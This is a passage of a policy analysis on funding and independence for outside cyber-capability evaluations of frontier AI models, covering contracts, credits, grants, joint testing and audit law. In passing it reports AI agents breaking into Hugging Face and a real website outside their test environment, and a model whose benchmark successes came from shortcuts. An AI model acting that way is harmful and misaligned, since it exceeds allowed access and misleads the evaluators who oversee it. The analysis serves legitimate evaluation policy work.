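The table combines money, staff and access. Its entries are judgements based on the three bills, except where an organisation has already done the work.

| Evaluator | Small CTF study | Full CTF suite | New range and human baselines | Unreleased model with safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for their own models |
| AISI | Yes | Yes | Yes, several a year | Yes, if the developer agrees |
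| CAISI | Yes | Yes | Probably one a year | If the developer agrees |
| Irregular | Yes | Yes | Yes, if clients cover the cost | If the developer agrees |
| METR | Yes | Yes | Affordable once, but outside its main work | Has tested internal models at four companies |
| Lyptus Research | Yes | With new funding | No | Needs an agreement |
| University group | Yes | With a large grant and existing tasks | Only with partners | Needs an agreement |

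The public depends on developers and a handful of outside organisations for the most demanding tests. Even well-funded testers sometimes reach different conclusions. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra posed a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In AISI's tests, the same model broke into Zero Energy, a network with strong defences, in every completed run. Both findings may be correct, because the targets differed and a router error in AISI's tests gave the model extra access. But a government that had paid for only one of these tests would judge the risk differently depending on which one it chose.

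Until AISI tests other developers' frontier models on Zero Energy, nobody can say how those models compare with OpenAI's on that range.

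## Who pays for outsiders: contracts, credits, grants and shared tools

If evaluators can't afford the larger cyber tests alone, a developer may hire them or let them use its models for free. Governments and donors may fund them, and other evaluators may share software, tests or results. These arrangements cover different parts of the cost, and some give the developer a say over what the evaluator publishes.

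### Contracts with developers

OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The payment can be money, API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models) or both, and it never depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment.

In return, assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI reviews what they write before they publish it, which it says is to protect confidential information and check facts. But the contract excerpts it released require its written approval before an assessor publishes research, and they don't list the grounds on which it may refuse. They also treat the assessor's own work product as confidential.

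Irregular probably assessed GPT-6 Astra under terms like these. It writes that it "worked with OpenAI" on the tests, but doesn't say who paid, how much, or who approved the text. OpenAI reviewed Irregular's earlier assessment of GPT-5 before publication. The two companies have worked together since at least 2025, when OpenAI named Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, among its outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

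The arrangement produced evidence that few outsiders could have afforded to gather. Irregular's hardest suite has 226 challenges that use current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. After the runs, Irregular also has to report each newly discovered flaw to the people who can fix it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should charge a full commercial price, and it asks its own clients for "fair market value". It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and any other grants or investments from organisations it tests. Staff with a financial interest in a client take no part in that client's evaluation. Unlike free use of a model, a full fee can cover wages and new tasks.

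Hiring outsiders to check a developer's tests costs less than hiring them to repeat the work. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the big developers could have repeated this, so OpenAI paid for the experiments and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the final training process. A similar review of a cyber range would save outsiders the cost of building one, but they would see only the evidence the developer chose to share.

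Developers also decide when to ask for outside help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate". An evaluator that relies on contracts therefore may not get to test the model it is most worried about.

### Free use of models

METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. In summer 2026, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They used about $400,000 of free API credits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

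This was an incident investigation, not a cyber evaluation, but the same credits would have paid for the model use in more than five runs of the full CTF suite. The investigators needed so much because they relied on AI agents to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI also raised the limits on how fast they could use its models, an increase that an ordinary customer with $400,000 might not have been able to buy.

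OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply to test the company's next models before release. This helps a university group that has its own staff and tasks but no agreement with a developer.

Credits from one developer normally pay only for that developer's models. An evaluator comparing models from several companies needs an agreement with each company or has to buy the remaining tokens. If the evaluator gives the models covered by credits more attempts or longer runs, the comparison becomes unfair.

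Credits also leave the evaluator to pay for human review, which can change a result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which first put the model's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR's reviewers found that some of the successes came from shortcuts.

Evaluators given models with safeguards off also have to pay for security. OpenAI (2026) reports that a configuration error at Irregular connected supposedly isolated CTFs to the internet. One fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Irregular paused the evaluations and had to investigate, repair its systems and add protections. OpenAI announced a review of its rules for outside cyber tests, including isolation, monitoring and when to stop a run, but didn't offer to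 pay for the extra engineering.

### Governments and donors

Governments can pay for costs that credits leave out. In October 2024, AISI opened a scheme offering researchers in universities, industry and civil society grants of up to £200,000 (about $260,000) per project. It announced 20 recipients the following April. The scheme funded work on making society more resilient to AI, so a cyber evaluation would have had to fit that purpose.

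AISI's Alignment Project is larger. By February 2026, AISI and its partners had committed £27 million and chosen a first group of 60 projects. If all the money went to that group, the average grant would be £450,000 (about $585,000), more than the $515,000 estimated above for a cyber programme with a new range and human baselines. But the project funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, so a team that wants to build a range can't count on getting a grant.

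Bounties are easier for individuals to win because applicants don't need an institution's backing. AISI's bounties paid only for writing a task, not for running it on a series of models.

Governments also buy specific work, such as SpecterOps' help with Zero Energy, RAND's human study and METR's advice to the EU's AI Office. A contract can cover wages and overheads, but the customer chooses the question.

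Donations give an evaluator more freedom. METR received its first large institutional funding through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund ambitious proposals. METR now lists foundations, individual donors and AISI among its supporters. Much smaller grants paid for Lyptus Research's cyber study. Donors can fund salaries and long projects, but they are not obliged to keep giving.

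METR has made its fundraising harder in order to protect its independence. In an earlier post, Elizabeth Barnes wrote that METR would accept donations from employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, which rules out many people who understand its work and have money to give. Barnes also wrote that limited funds restrict how many researchers METR can hire.

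### Governments that test together

Joint testing lets governments share the work as well as the results. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release and four days before the planned release of its weights.

They saved time and money by using two existing tests, ExploitBench and AISI's range The Last Ones. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built ExploitBench, a public set of 41 browser-engine bugs. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never gained the ability to run its own code on a target. The most capable models gained it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

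On the range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. An evaluator that paid for only a few attempts could easily have missed that success.

Neither institute published its costs or how the two divided them. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run of GLM-5.2 cost $46. If Kimi K3 cost the same to run, the ten range attempts would have cost no more than $460, far less than the savings on construction.

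Testing quickly made the result less certain. Moonshot's hosting arrangements allowed the institutes to run only some of their usual tests, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so their estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. A quick joint test is good for telling whether a new model needs urgent attention, but a precise measurement requires a wider range of tasks.

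AISI had already worked this way in late 2024, when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, jointly with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later changed its focus to the science of evaluation. Its joint exercises include the CTF trial with two anonymised models. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance to third-party evaluators.

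Shared methods help smaller institutes avoid expensive mistakes. France's institute, for example, has written advice for evaluators with limited money, staff and computing. According to AISI's summary, evaluators should first establish whether a result would matter to a decision. A government that only needs to know whether a model can finish a certain attack may not need to pay for a precise success rate. Institutes that follow this advice still need specialists to run the test.

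### Shared software and results

AISI gives away much of its evaluation software. It released Inspect in 2024 and has since added ready-made tests, as well as tools for isolating agents and analysing transcripts. In June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook, along with parts of the software behind its own evaluations. A later tool, Transect, helps staff follow what an agent did and check their conclusions against the transcript.

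Free software matters most to evaluators with small budgets. In the $9,200 CTF study costed above, the researcher's preparation accounts for $8,000. If shared tools halved that, the study would cost 43% less. Halving set-up costs would reduce the cost of the full CTF suite by about 7%, and the cost of the programme with a new range by less than 2%.

The US standards agency, NIST, is sharing test data through a new platform that will grade models in selected fields (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The data are exclusive, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. Cyber evaluators can't use the platform yet, as its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

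The EvalEval Coalition wants evaluators to reuse one another's results. A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark because earlier evaluators published only a score. The coalition's common format, Every Eval Ever, records results in enough detail for others to build on. It comes with software that converts logs from several testing packages, including Inspect. Dozens of contributors have added results.

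In the coalition's article, Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than every known method of shortening benchmarks. That seems too optimistic for agent tests, because using a result twice halves its cost per user, while the same article reports that shorter agent benchmarks cut costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. But the two savings can be combined, and reuse doesn't require dropping difficult tasks.

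Reuse also has limits as a check on developers. A university that reanalyses a developer's logs may find cheating or a scoring mistake, but it would need new runs to tell whether a better scaffold or a larger token budget would have revealed a more dangerous ability.

### Why cyber tests are hard to share

Publishing a cyber task can spoil it, because models may then learn or look up the solution. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, and advises evaluators to check whether a model can recite details of a task before starting it. Question sets have the same problem, but replacing a question costs far less than replacing a cyber range.

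Publication can also help attackers, especially when an agent has broken into widely used software, because the transcript may contain a working attack on thousands of real systems. If the agent only solved an invented puzzle, the transcript mostly gives away the answer to that puzzle. Irregular withheld the technical details of the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found because some of them may still be present in software people are using.

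Even when a transcript is harmless, the evaluator may not have the right to release it. METR included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning in its private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Outside researchers therefore had less evidence to check METR's reading of the incident.

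In February 2026, AISI reported that the International Network's members still regarded how much information evaluators should share as an open question. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much openness as possible by default, including enough detail for others to repeat a test where feasible, with an exception for sensitive material such as cyber datasets.

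Evaluators could share more without releasing their tasks. They could publish each run's token count, cost, stopping point and result, with a code in place of the task's name. Other researchers could then calculate the cost per success and see whether a token cap had affected the scores, but they could not check whether the tasks were fair or the successes genuine. To allow those checks, evaluators would have to let trusted outsiders inspect the tasks in private, or publish the tasks once models had solved them so often that the results no longer measured anything.

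### Whether a supplied evaluator can be independent

Evaluators who depend on a developer may go easy on it. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) compare them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They point out that an evaluator can also lose its independence by relying on a single client, holding shares in a client or hoping for a job there. They cite research on financial auditing which finds that such incentives bias conclusions in management's favour.

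An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the company it evaluates. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI supplied the credits and the evidence and could redact any non-public information. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued against calling such a report independent, because OpenAI could refuse future access or stop providing free tokens if it disliked the report.

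METR's own account supports part of this criticism. METR says it needs good relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It admits these concerns affected its judgement while drafting and editing the report, although it stands by its conclusions.

METR's report was independent of OpenAI in some respects. It disclosed that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack, which was unflattering to the company. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more. METR also stated that, except where it said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but most published evaluations offer less assurance.

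Payment by AI developers is probably a smaller threat to an evaluator's independence than their control over access and publication. Large companies routinely pay the firms that audit their accounts, and an auditor with many clients can afford to lose one. An evaluator of unreleased models has few possible clients, and only OpenAI can give it access to OpenAI's next model.

AISI has public money and METR relies mainly on donations, so the usual defence of developer funding, that no one else will pay, is too strong. METR could have bought the $400,000 of tokens itself, for about 5% of its 2024 spending. But AISI and METR are unusually well funded, and many smaller evaluators would have to stop testing expensive models if they refused help from developers. Apollo Research presents payment by clients as a practical arrangement until something better exists.

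Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund instead. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. The Frontier Model Forum could start it by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. Even $10 million would pay for 19 programmes like the $515,000 one, but the fund would also have to cover other kinds of risk.

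The fund would stop companies from choosing evaluators they expected to be lenient. It would not by itself give evaluators access to unreleased models, and companies could still withdraw if contributions were voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie therefore also call for guaranteed access, a protected way for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

They would also make evaluators change clients after a set period. This works less well for hands-on cyber tests than for financial audits, because a new evaluator would need its own private tasks or ranges, which could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to build. Its scores also might not be comparable with its predecessor's. The fund could reduce this problem by owning the ranges and lending them to whichever evaluator it appointed.

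### What the law requires developers to pay for

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors, but it doesn't appear to require them to pay for hacking tests. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must retain an independent auditor every year from January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer hires the auditor, so it presumably pays the fee.

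The auditor checks compliance and internal controls. According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit covers the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. If a developer promises in its framework to run a cyber range test before each release, the auditor could check that the test took place but would not have to run one.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most hacking. The Illinois General Assembly's text limits it to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could fully follow its own framework without paying anyone to test whether its model can break into an ordinary company.

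Illinois addresses some worries about auditors' independence. Developers must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted report. The rule on financial interests can't forbid the audit fee, so it probably covers shares and similar stakes.

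Other developer rules help outside evaluators less. California and New York require no independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Illinois developers must also pay fees to the state, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, but nothing in its summary of the law indicates that the money is reserved for testing.

The EU comes closer to requiring outside tests of the models themselves. Koivula and Tlaie write that its code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent assessments in certain situations. The code covers offensive cyber capability, but it doesn't prescribe a cyber range or define what counts as appropriate access in practice. Koivula and Tlaie also say that demand for independent assessments is growing without a suitable way to pay for them.

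Outsiders can't check the US government's voluntary testing framework in the same way. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

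### The costs left to the evaluator

The arrangements differ most in whether they pay for people. Free tokens and software lower the cost of running a test, but someone still has to employ the specialists who build it and interpret the results.

| Arrangement | Documented sum or terms | What it can cover | What the evaluator still has to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer contract | No published price for the GPT-6 Astra assessment | Agreed work and model use | Anything outside the fee, such as replacing worn-out private tasks |
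| Free model use | About $400,000 for METR's investigation | Tokens for one developer's models | Staff, machines, tasks and human baselines |
| AISI bounty | £3,000 to £15,000 per task | Writing a successful task | Rejected designs and later runs |
| AISI grant | Up to £200,000 per project | Agreed project costs, including staff | Costs above the limit and upkeep after the project ends |
| Joint government test | No published division of costs | Use of a partner's tests and expertise | Each institute's own staff and systems |
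| Shared software | Free | Part of the set-up | Nearly everything else |

A university group could combine several of these. If every developer supplied free tokens, the full CTF suite would cost the group about $36,000 instead of $107,000. A maximum AISI grant would cover that and leave more than $220,000 for salaries and other work.

With free tokens and a new range, the programme would cost about $434,000, which is $174,000 more than the grant. Borrowing an existing private range instead would save the group $250,000 and bring the programme within the grant. The group would then need a partner willing to trust it with the range, and enough security staff to keep the agents inside it.
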